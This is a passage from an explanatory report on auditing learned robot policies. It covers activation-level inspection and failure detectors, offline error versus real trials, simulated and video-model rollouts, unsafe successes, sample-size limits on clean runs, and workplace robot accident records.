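| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0% |

These percentages leave out steps at which the robot's movement resembled both tasks about equally. Such steps are very rare for π0.5 but make up 60% for X-VLA, so its 99.8% covers only the other 40% and is much weaker evidence than it looks. GR00T's figure falls to 6.7% if one compares the gripper's velocity instead of the commands. SmolVLA's figure is the average of 78.6% for injection into the action expert and 25.6% for injection into the vision-language part. Random activations scored 45 to 50% in π0.5, so the overall results for GR00T and SmolVLA may be little better than chance.

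What the experiment proves also depends on where the researchers injected the activations. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, numbered from zero, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two. After them, the network does little more than convert the activations into movements. Replaying these activations may therefore be almost the same as replaying the recorded movements, in which case even a network that normally tracks objects perfectly would follow the old path. The test with random activations doesn't rule this out, because replaying movements would also require the right activations. On the real arm, the researchers also reused the random noise from which π0.5 generates its actions, which brings the experiment closer to an exact replay.

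This could also explain part of SmolVLA's resistance. For technical reasons, the injection replaced only one component of each layer's output in that model, and information about the visible scene could bypass it. Grant and colleagues instead attribute the resistance to SmolVLA's design, in which the action expert's layers alternate between taking in information from the vision-language model and processing the planned actions. Injection into early layers would be a better test of motor programs, because the later layers could still respond to the camera image.

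### When somebody moves the object

The theory of coordinate-bound programs would explain a well-known weakness, which is that these robots often fail when objects are moved slightly. Grant and colleagues describe a robot that reliably puts a tin of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor. They also cite results from LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with slightly altered scenes. After small changes in object position, OpenVLA and an earlier relative of π0.5 failed every task, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. On the original scenes, such models often succeed more than 90% of the time.

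According to the theory, the network uses the camera image to identify which familiar scene it is in, then produces the path that worked there during training. As long as objects stay roughly where they were, this looks the same as actually tracking them. If a gripper opens to 8 centimetres and the cup is 6 centimetres wide, the old path still works when the cup is shifted by up to about 1 centimetre to either side. If somebody moves the cup by 5 centimetres, the gripper hits it or misses it, even though it is in plain view.

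The unedited robot's behaviour is evidence against a strong version of this theory. In the real-arm trials, π0.5 without injection went to the moved object, so the network could adjust its path by 10 to 15 centimetres. Grant and colleagues also concede that the programs may use coordinates relative to the scene instead of the workspace. They didn't try moving the whole simulated scene, which would show which coordinates the programs use.

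Huang and colleagues, who saw a retrained π0.5 fail on real robots when objects moved, suspect instead that training on a small set of new tasks degrades the part of the network that processes images. Grant and colleagues reply that the relevant information is intact, since their probes could read it with over 99% accuracy. But those probes identified the type of instruction, while an image-processing fault would affect the network's estimate of the object's position. An auditor could check this with a probe for object position. If the probe's estimate stays the same when the object in the picture moves, the fault is in the network's image processing. If the estimate changes but the planned path doesn't, the fault is in a later stage.

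The failures are well established. Coordinate-bound programs are a plausible explanation, but the injection experiments don't prove it. An auditor can act on the failures without knowing which explanation is right, because both suggest testing with objects in unfamiliar places.

### An accurate copy that stops the robot

Features are useful to an auditor only if the autoencoder captures what the network needs to act. Researchers usually judge this by the share of variance explained, which measures how closely the reconstructions match the activations. Jin and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked.

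| Network and layer | Variance explained | Success without replacement | Success with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (the last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (the last) | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The most accurate reconstruction in the table stopped the robot completely, while less accurate ones did not impair its performance. In π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95% for every layer Jin and colleagues tested.

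An autoencoder can explain nearly all of an activation's variance and still lose information the robot needs, because the score depends mostly on whatever varies most. Suppose an activation has two parts, one with a variance of 999 and the other with a variance of 1. An autoencoder that copies the larger part perfectly and discards the smaller one explains 99.9% of the variance. If the smaller part determines when the gripper closes, a robot running on the reconstructed activation can no longer do its task.

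Jin and colleagues trace OpenVLA's failure to the way it outputs actions. Each action has seven numbers with 256 possible values, or bins, like the commands that Hoffmann and Patni describe. OpenVLA outputs one token for each number, and a small error in the activations can make it choose a different bin. If each token had a 5% chance of this, about 30% of actions would contain at least one wrong number. OpenVLA also generates the tokens one after another, so an early mistake can affect the later ones.

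The robot's surroundings then make the problem permanent. In most failed runs, the network's actions shrank to almost nothing. The arm hardly moved, so the next camera image looked the same as the last, and the network again output almost no movement. An offline test could reveal the wrong bins but not this stall, because the images in a recording keep changing whatever the network outputs. A low held-out error therefore wouldn't rule out a stall.

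π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, so a small error in its activations usually causes only a small error in movement. Grant and colleagues have good supporting evidence. They found the same collapse in OpenVLA, but a version that outputs continuous numbers, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 99.2% success with an autoencoder in place. Continuous outputs aren't always enough, though. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 actions in a chunk before reconstructing them, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The reconstruction still explained over 95% of the variance. The averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

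Even an autoencoder that preserves behaviour can leave an auditor without the features that matter for safety. Jin and colleagues rank features by whether their activity changes at important moments, such as a grasp or a release, which they identify from the gripper's path alone. They note that this misses events that leave the path unchanged, such as an object slipping. If a hot cup slides out of the fingers while the arm carries on as planned, the method records no event, so no feature can score highly for detecting it. They suggest adding data on contact, force and the movement of objects.

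### Predicting failure from activations

Auditors could also train a detector to tell successful runs from failing ones by their activations, without working out what the activations represent. *SAFE* (2025) describes such a detector, a small network that takes the activations of a VLA's last layer as input and outputs a score that rises as the run goes wrong. It is trained on rollouts that people or a simulator have labelled as successes or failures. In plots of the activations, failing runs of different tasks ended up in the same region, which suggests why the detector might work on new tasks.

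The usual measure for these detectors is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50% for guessing. Averaged over four simulated combinations of model and benchmark, the two versions of the detector in *SAFE* reached 81 to 82% on tasks they had trained on and slightly less, 77 to 78%, on unseen tasks. At 78%, the failed run still gets the lower score in about one comparison in five.

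Ahmed and colleagues fed their named features into a failure detector, which scored 99.1% for π0.5 in simulation, about the same as with all the activations. With the named features, it caught 99% of failures and gave a false alarm in 3% of successful runs. This test used familiar tasks with new starting positions, so the results aren't comparable with the 77 to 78% on unseen tasks.

The detector was much weaker on a real arm. It scored 70% on a task with a pot and a stove and 60% on stacking cups, and neither result is clearly better than guessing. Ahmed and colleagues think it had too little recorded failure to learn from, because the operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong. Their best version scored 84% and 70%. It caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task but none of the runs that failed on the first cup.

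Named features should also show what went wrong when a robot fails. For example, if the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the network is probably about to close the gripper too early. A language model that wrote short diagnoses from these patterns identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The list of concepts was too coarse to separate many of the types.

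Labelled failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid them by measuring how unusual the activations are. They calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the last layer's activations over the training data. During a run, the score for new activations f is

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The first score is the squared distance of the network's activations from their training average, giving more weight to deviations in directions that varied little in training. The second score doesn't use activations. It compares the later part of each action chunk with the start of the next one, because repeated changes of plan are often a sign that the robot is failing at its task.

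Seligmann and colleagues tested both scores on real robots, using a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On a task with blocks, the score based on π0.5's activations reached 0.73 and the one based on comparing chunks reached 0.95. On a task with a drawer, the activations did slightly better, with 0.69 against 0.62. With another model in a kitchen task, both reached the maximum of 1. Combining the two scores was more reliable across tasks than either alone.

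*ActProbe* (2026) reports that two signals from the robot's actions are enough to raise an alarm: how consistent successive chunks of actions are, and how large the movements are. If this holds up generally, an alarm may not need access to the inside of the network, which would help auditors whose supplier keeps the weights secret. Activations would still have an advantage when the robot moves smoothly and confidently towards the wrong object.

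There is little evidence on whether failure detectors work on unfamiliar robots. *SAFE* trained and tested separate detectors for two simulated robots and leaves open whether either detector would work on the other robot. Ahmed and colleagues, and Seligmann and colleagues, also fitted their detectors to each network they tested. *FPC-VLA* (2025) moved a failure supervisor from one simulated robot to another without retraining, and the second robot achieved competitive success rates. But that supervisor answers questions about the task in ordinary language and doesn't read the policy's activations, so the result doesn't show that a detector that reads activations would transfer.

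Monitoring a robot's activations for signs of failure will probably produce false alarms and late warnings. A new gripper changes the camera image, which can make the activations unusual even when the robot is working well. A worn brake may go undetected until the arm has overshot, because the activations don't change until the sensors register the error.

### What inspection can contribute to an audit

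The Physical AI Safety Institute, whose founders include researchers from Häon and colleagues' project, argues for more of this research in *The Case for Physical AI Safety*. It is less worried about robots that often fail, which nobody will buy, than about robots that do well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm. A fault that appears in one run in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 rollouts. An auditor who can recognise the fault in the network's activations doesn't have to wait for it to happen.

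The Institute proposes looking for features that represent fragile objects, nearby people and limits on force. Such features would be more useful for safety than most of those researchers have named so far. Ahmed and colleagues' concepts, for example, cover the gripper, the object and the stage of the task, but not people. The Institute expects difficulties, because public robot datasets are small and narrow for training autoencoders, and many methods used on chatbots may not work on some types of action expert.

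So far, rollouts have done more of the work than the phrase "looking inside" suggests. Häon and colleagues named neurons from the weights alone, but the autoencoder studies and most of the failure detectors learned from activations recorded during rollouts. An auditor could sometimes use recorded demonstrations instead, though these contain few failures. Rollouts were also necessary to check most of the findings:

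| Question | Evidence without a new rollout | Result of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Do "low" neurons lower the arm? | The neurons favour words about lowness | The arm carried the toy lower |
| Does π0.5 obey "don't"? | A probe can identify the type of instruction | It did the task in 29 of 30 runs |
| Does the autoencoder keep what OpenVLA needs? | It explains 99.9% of the variance | Success fell from 68% to zero |
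| Does a "+x" feature in π0.5 push the arm that way? | The name fits new recordings, but a calculation gives the opposite sign | The arm moved the opposite way |

Inspection is most useful for detection. If a probe for a child's hand finds nothing in the activations when a hand is in view, the auditor has good reason to suspect a fault without having to move the robot's arm. The published studies haven't yet shown that inspection finds dangerous faults before trials do. Grant and colleagues looked for the cause of failures with moved objects after LIBERO-PRO had already revealed them.

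Predicting what a robot will do is harder, and the failure detectors only partly do this. They raise an alarm during a run, whereas an auditor usually wants to know beforehand what the robot will do. The alarm may also come too late. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues' detector typically raised it ten steps after the failure began. At 20 steps a second, that is a delay of half a second, long enough for a cup to fall from a table to the floor.

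None of the results comes close to assurance. The detectors learn to recognise failed tasks, so a run in which the robot delivers the cup but hits somebody on the way counts as a success. The alarm threshold in *SAFE* has a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs, not missed failures, and it assumes new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

Rare failures would also make the alarms hard to use. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails and a detector performs as well as Ahmed and colleagues' did in simulation. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 99 of the 100 failures but give about 3,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 31 would be real. Stopping 3,000 times unnecessarily may be acceptable for a slow warehouse arm, but a humanoid carrying a full pan down stairs may not be able to stop safely.

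## Offline scores compared with trials on real robots

The commonest offline test of a robot network uses its outputs, not its activations. It is the held-out error, the average gap between the network's actions and a demonstrator's on recordings kept out of training. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, calculates it as

error = (1 / NHJ) · Σ |â − a|

Here a is the demonstrator's command to one joint at one moment, and â is the network's. The sum covers N camera frames, J joints and the H steps that the robot would carry out before it needs new commands. If the demonstrator turned the elbow to 40 degrees and the network outputs 43, the sum grows by 3.

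Offline scoring is attractive because it takes much less work than real trials. Cowling scored 700 saved versions of various networks without moving a robot. The same project's 1,340 real trials took 17 days, and somebody had to put the objects back by hand after each one. The theorems on compounding errors show that a low held-out error can't guarantee success, but it might still predict success well in practice. If it does, an auditor could skip most of the trials.

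### Four networks and a green ball

Cowling tested four kinds of network on an SO-101, an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball between two red ones and drop it in a basket. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 are VLAs that had already been trained on data from other robots. Cowling trained each kind on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, usually several times with different random seeds, and kept another 25 demonstrations for measuring the error. The comparison covers 82 trained networks and 930 real rollouts.

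Within each kind of network, those with lower error tended to succeed more often. But more demonstrations improve both error and success, so Cowling also calculated what the correlation would be if success depended only on the number of demonstrations. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean that the network with the lower error always did better.

| Network | Error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among networks with the same demonstrations |
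|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed recordings | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

An auditor who already knew how many demonstrations a network had trained on would have learned almost nothing more from its error. None of the values in the last column is distinguishable from zero, partly because ten trials are a crude measurement. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), the companion paper that describes the trials, reports that two tests of the same network differed by an average of two successes in ten, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.

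Offline error was a worse predictor of success across different kinds of network. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so the networks with lower errors mostly did worse on the robot. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

That comparison is partly unfair because errors grow as a network predicts further ahead, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over only 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only pair scored over the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

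### Arms that never start

The most common failure, in which the arm never left its rest position, explains most of that difference. It happened in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts and 96% of rollouts for Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings, but never for ACT or π0.5.

The recordings began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy apparently learned from these frames to stay still at the rest position. On the robot, staying still hardly changes the camera image, so the policy keeps repeating the mistake. Something similar happened when OpenVLA stalled on reconstructed activations.

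Recordings of demonstrations can't show a robot failing to start, because the demonstrator always moves eventually and later frames show the task under way whatever the network outputs. During the pause before the demonstrator moves, staying still is the correct output, so a network that would never start scores well on those frames. The pauses made up about 17% of all frames.

Cowling then cut the pauses out and trained Diffusion Policy again. The arm failed to start in 15 of 150 rollouts, down from 106 of 110, and succeeded in 49 of 150, up from 3 of 110. The held-out error did not predict this improvement. It was slightly higher for the retrained networks, though it was measured on a different set of frames.

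Lighting also affected the results, because the room was darker during the trials than during the recordings. In brighter light, five of the untrimmed Diffusion Policy networks started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. Held-out recordings made in the original light can't reveal that weakness either.

Held-out error predicts success better when only rollouts in which the arm started moving are counted. Among these, the correlation between SmolVLA's held-out error and its success was −0.81. SmolVLA and π0.5, which had nearly equal errors, succeeded in 71% and 73% of the rollouts that started. Held-out error therefore seems to give some information about how well a network does the task. It may still add little beyond what the number of demonstrations already indicates, because SmolVLA's error follows that number almost perfectly.

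Cowling suggests an offline test for the missing part. An auditor would give the network the opening frames of a recording, in which the arm is at rest, and check whether its commands would move the arm within a second. If this works, auditors could detect the problem without a robot, although it took hundreds of rollouts to show that the test was needed.

These results all come from one task on one cheap arm in one laboratory. Failures to start may be rare on other robots, especially if their developers already remove pauses from the recordings. The blind spot in offline scores is more general, because a recording contains only situations that the demonstrator got into.

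### Sixty-seven other measures

Held-out error might be the wrong measure. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested 67 alternatives on a much harder task, in which a five-fingered hand had to move a network cable's plug from one socket to another with millimetre precision. The alternatives included errors against the demonstrator, the smoothness of the predicted path, the network's uncertainty and the stability of its internal features. The team tried 281 networks in about 1,700 real trials.

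Only five of the 67 measures passed the team's checks, which corrected for the number of measures tried and required that no single network accounted for the result. All five describe how short, direct and smooth the hand's predicted path is, and they agree so closely that they amount to one measure. Their correlations with successful insertion ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, so networks that predicted shorter, smoother paths tended to do better. When a network's predictions jitter, the hand tends to hover at the socket and miss it.

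Even this held for only 21 networks, all of one type and all for the insertion step. No measure worked for comparing different types of network, and none predicted whether the hand would get the plug out of the first socket. Abbas and colleagues think this is because grasps fail at first contact, which a replayed recording doesn't reproduce. The surroundings also affected the results. In direct sunlight, one pair of networks inserted the plug in 8 of 10 trials, but with a tighter socket it succeeded in only 2 of 10, even though its scores on the old recordings could not have changed between the two tests.

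Auditors also need to check which measure a supplier is quoting. Developers often report validation loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, calculated on held-out recordings. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, this loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted action rather than how good its final action is. In Cowling's experiments, the loss rose to between two and five times its starting value during training, while the error in the actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. For the 21 insertion networks, the correlation between validation loss and success was +0.08.

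The best results for an offline score come from Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*. They argue that the ordinary error mostly measures moments when precision matters little. A robot moving a bottle can carry it high or low without harm, but has to grasp it exactly. They had an AI model pick out the decisive moments in each recording, calculated the error only at those moments, and adjusted for how the robot blends and times its actions. Across 27 networks in simulation, the error's correlation with success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87.

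Results on a real arm were mixed. The new score ranked the networks perfectly for pouring water, but for unplugging something in unfamiliar surroundings the correlation was +0.40, which is the wrong sign. Each ranking covers only four networks, so a random order would be perfect one time in 24. The four were also trained on different amounts of data, so the score may again have reflected the amount of data. For unplugging, different people recorded the training and held-out demonstrations, and a network can score worse for not copying the style of the held-out ones.

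Huang and colleagues don't claim that their score can replace rollouts. The score also leaves out most of the time the arm spends travelling between objects, which is a drawback for safety audits because a bystander may be more likely to be in the arm's way then than during the grasp.

### Simulated rooms

A simulator restores the loop without the hardware, so an arm that never starts can stay still in simulation too.

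Older simulated benchmarks are a poor guide to real performance. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all the VLAs it tested scored between 90 and 95% on the simulated benchmark LIBERO, although the same networks ranged from good to bad on real robots. Its method uses software to turn a few minutes of video of a real room into a nearly photorealistic simulated scene, in which a physics program calculates how objects move. Across six such scenes, the correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 (+1 would be perfect agreement), and the lowest was 0.81.

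These figures depend on briefly training each network on simulated recordings to get it used to small differences in lighting and shadow, so the network in the simulator is not exactly the one on the robot. *PolaRiS* does much worse without this step. *SimFoundry* (2026), which also builds simulated scenes for testing real-world networks, reports an average correlation more than 0.59 higher than that of *PolaRiS* when both tested the same unmodified networks.

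The simulation's physics is less realistic than its images. Jain and colleagues used the simulator's default contact settings and let users estimate the objects' masses. That may be good enough to rank networks that put rigid objects into bowls, but it is a weak basis for calculating how hard a gripper would press on a hand. They also warn that soft objects and complicated contacts remain difficult to simulate.

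In *X2Real* (2026), simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.96 on general handling tasks, but only 0.84 over all tasks, including three precision tasks on which the simulated robot did badly. *X2Real* attributes the remaining gap to the simulator, the controller or the rendering, without establishing which. In another task, the robot succeeded in every real trial and in 80% of simulated ones, but it did the task differently in simulation, which an auditor comparing only success rates would have missed.

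### Rollouts inside a video model

A newer approach replaces physics equations with a video model, trained on recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. The policy network receives the predicted images and chooses its next commands, the video model predicts the images that would follow, and the cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight networks on a two-armed robot. The model ranked the networks accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the trials showed. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance more than a changed background or extra items on the table.

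The team then used it to search for dangerous behaviour by editing hazards into pictures of the scene and letting the network act. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot moved its gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the laptop while a pair of scissors was still lying on it. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved the same way.

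The search was especially useful because it put nobody's hand at risk and found faults that depend on the scene, the instruction and the robot's movements together. But the images don't show how hard the gripper pressed, which determines whether the person would have been hurt. The video model also simulated contact between small objects poorly, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Each run lasted only eight seconds.

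Finding nothing in such a search would be much weaker evidence, because many video models show robots succeeding at tasks that the real robots fail. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed to lift a milk carton while the model generated a video of a clean lift, probably because the model had been trained mostly on recordings of successes.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often world models predict success for actions that fail. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to confirm which ones failed. A model trained on standard data predicted success for 80% of 484 confirmed failures. Adding confirmed failures to the training data cut this to 38% on average. On a real arm, the share fell from 90% to 33%. However, one of the retrained models also wrongly predicted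 failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31%.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video models get the details of failure right by running the same policy networks in seven video models and in a physics simulator. For success rates, the best video model had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator, compared with 0.942 between two runs of the simulator. The video models were almost useless for identifying the stage of a task at which different networks fail.

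The video models were also poor at finding the point where a small change makes a network fail. In one test, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a network's success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, 95% of the predictions understated the effect.

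Google's better results are probably due in part to its large set of robot recordings and to ranking tests on scenes similar to those recordings. Better data can help smaller projects too. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a video model on a robot's own unsupervised play, and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates. The failures it predicted also broadly matched those of real robots. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations with real results on tasks that included threading a rope and sweeping up piles.

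A video model represents a robot's body only as well as its training recordings do. If a gear wears or a maintenance firm fits a stiffer gripper, the predicted images won't change until somebody records the altered robot and retrains the model. Such a change may make predictions about a particular machine inaccurate, even if the rankings remain correct.

### Unsafe runs that count as successes

Almost all of these comparisons measure whether the robot did its task, so an arm that never starts counts as a failure even though it is harmless. In 48 of Cowling's 1,340 trials, the arm collided with the basket, the table or the camera. The network with the lowest success rate, Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings, had at most one collision in its 110 rollouts, because 106 never started and three succeeded.

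A robot can also complete its task unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, a bystander object moved more than 5 millimetres, or the robot tilted something by more than 15 degrees while carrying it. Fifteen networks succeeded in over 90% of tabletop runs, yet 18 to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In simulated kitchens, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

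The more successful network wasn't always the safer one. A version of GR00T had a success rate 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, but it completed 72.0% of its runs safely, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA. *OopsieVerse* (2026), which simulates damage to objects, found that a GR00T network often finished household tasks but broke things while doing them.

Some of these violations are trivial, such as pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres. The percentages also aren't injury rates, because Fan and colleagues' scenes contained no people. But they do show that a robot's success rate can't be used as a measure of its safety.

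Task success is also related to safety. *SafeManip* (2026) measured how often robots broke a safety rule when the rule applied, and the rate was about 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed runs as in successful ones. Held-out error might therefore help a little in predicting safety, but only through its link to success, which it predicts poorly.

### How many clean runs

Suppose an auditor does measure harm directly, on the right robot, and sees none. If the true chance of harm in a run is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

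(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With Cowling's schedule of up to 30 seconds for each run and 20 seconds for resetting the objects, the trials would take this long:

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the chance of harm per run | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 42 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 17 days without a break |
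| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | almost 5 years without a break |

Three hundred runs without harm support only the claim that harm occurs in under 1% of runs. A robot that does 1,000 jobs a day could stay below that limit and still harm somebody almost ten times a day. One harmful run among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble actual use. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 300 runs with the bottle at its first angle could all have succeeded, which would have given a limit of 1% on the failure rate, but the same network failed every time when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Similarly, repeating ten object placements thirty times each provides little evidence of how the robot would perform with an eleventh placement.

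Auditors can do enough simulated runs to reach the bottom row of the table, but the limit applies to the simulated robot. If the simulator leaves out whatever causes one real injury in 1,000 runs, three million clean simulated runs won't reveal it. The count of clean runs also restarts from zero after any change to the body, the low-level controller or the weights, unless the auditor can show that the change doesn't matter.

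## What accident and injury records show

A robot may pass several hundred trials without encountering the kind of event that injures people. Accident records describe such events, so auditors can use them to find out whether harm began in a neural network, other software, the robot's body, its surroundings or people's actions. The records are much weaker evidence of how often robots cause harm, and most concern robots without a learned network.

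### Who writes the records

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates deaths and serious injuries at work and publishes short summaries. A keyword search of these summaries is only a starting point. Twenty results for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, dated from 2019 to early 2024, include nine deaths, one of them from natural causes. The summaries tend to describe the worker's actions in some detail but leave out how the robot's software worked.

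OSHA also collects employers' reports of severe injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with fixed robots mainly caused amputated fingers and fractures of the head or torso. The 23 with mobile robots mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. These reports don't include minor injuries or near misses.

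Insurance claims include minor injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 2,399 claims by keyword. Three reviewers read each one and found that 1,076 concerned robots. About 85% of these involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting robot parts, so a robot-related injury doesn't always involve a moving robot. Each claim describes the event in one to three sentences, which is rarely enough to establish a technical cause.

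NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. These reports are especially relevant because self-driving cars use learned networks, but their weakness is that the company involved writes them.

News reports and videos are the main records of accidents with robots at public shows and in small laboratories. A video can show how a robot moved, but not which command it received or why. People are also far more likely to share a video of a thrashing humanoid than one of a crushed finger.

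### Forty-one deaths and no rate

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the most detailed count of deaths. Layne, who works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then checked each match by hand. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years.

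| Circumstance | Deaths, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| The robot was fixed in place | 34 |
| The accident happened in manufacturing | 32 |
| The robot hit the worker while moving under its own power | 32 |
| The employer had more than 100 staff | 29 |
| Somebody was doing maintenance on the robot | 24 |

At least 12 of the deaths happened while somebody was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The number of deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the last 13.

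These figures don't give a death rate, because the census doesn't record how many hours people spent near robots. Yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 over almost the same period, so a steady number of deaths might mean that each robot became safer. It might also mean that most of the new robots went to other countries, or that fewer people worked close to each one.

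The figure for maintenance has the same problem. If maintenance made up 5% of the time people spent near robots, an hour of it was about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. If it made up half the time, an hour of it was only 1.4 times as deadly. The descriptions mention maintenance in 42% of deaths in the first half of the period and 73% in the second, but they also became more detailed, so it is unclear whether maintenance deaths became more common.

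Even the number of deaths is uncertain. NIOSH researchers had earlier identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). That is 20 more than Layne's count of 41, which covers a longer period. There is no agreed definition of a robot, so a count depends on the search words and on how strictly researchers check the matches. Layne thinks 41 may be too low, partly because the search left out words such as "manipulator".

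*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea over about a decade, 96% of them in manufacturing. Manufacturers also use 89% of the industrial robots, so their high share of the accidents is only weak evidence that a robot is more dangerous in a factory than elsewhere.

Most of Layne's cases appear to involve traditional industrial robots, which repeat programmed movements. These cases are evidence of how moving machines kill people, but they can't show whether an audit of a learned network would have prevented a death.

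### A worker inside the cell

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's summary of an accident on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old worker went into a robot cell, the enclosed area where robots work, to adjust a sensor. The worker asked the operator to restart the equipment and watched three robots complete two cycles without trouble. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The robot moved down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

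The summary mentions neither a learned network nor a malfunction. The robot may well have moved exactly as it did in the first two cycles. If so, only the worker's position had changed. An auditor would probably have found nothing wrong with the program, but one who examined the whole installation could have asked whether a person can walk up to the robot while it is running and what would then stop it.

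Other accidents also happened when somebody entered a cell to fix a problem. In Alabama in 2016, Regina Elsea, aged 20, entered a stopped robot station to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted and crushed her. According to Claims Journal (2016), OSHA found that the employer had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance.

Safety devices that detect an open door or a person at the entrance to a robot's enclosure don't detect whether the enclosure is empty. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a death in December 2024. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot when an 18-year-old technician went in to clean a sensor, but a colleague who didn't know anyone was inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the technician. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019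 case in which a worker went into a machine and closed the interlocked door, which normally keeps the machine from running while it is open. The robotic arm then struck the worker.

The surroundings can make an accident worse. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) describes a die-casting robot in Michigan that pinned a worker against a steel pole in 1984, then stalled and kept pressing. The pole was a safety device meant to restrict unwanted movements of the arm. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) adds that the worker had crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal and apparently thought the area behind the robot was safe. An audit that modelled the robot without the pole would have missed the danger.

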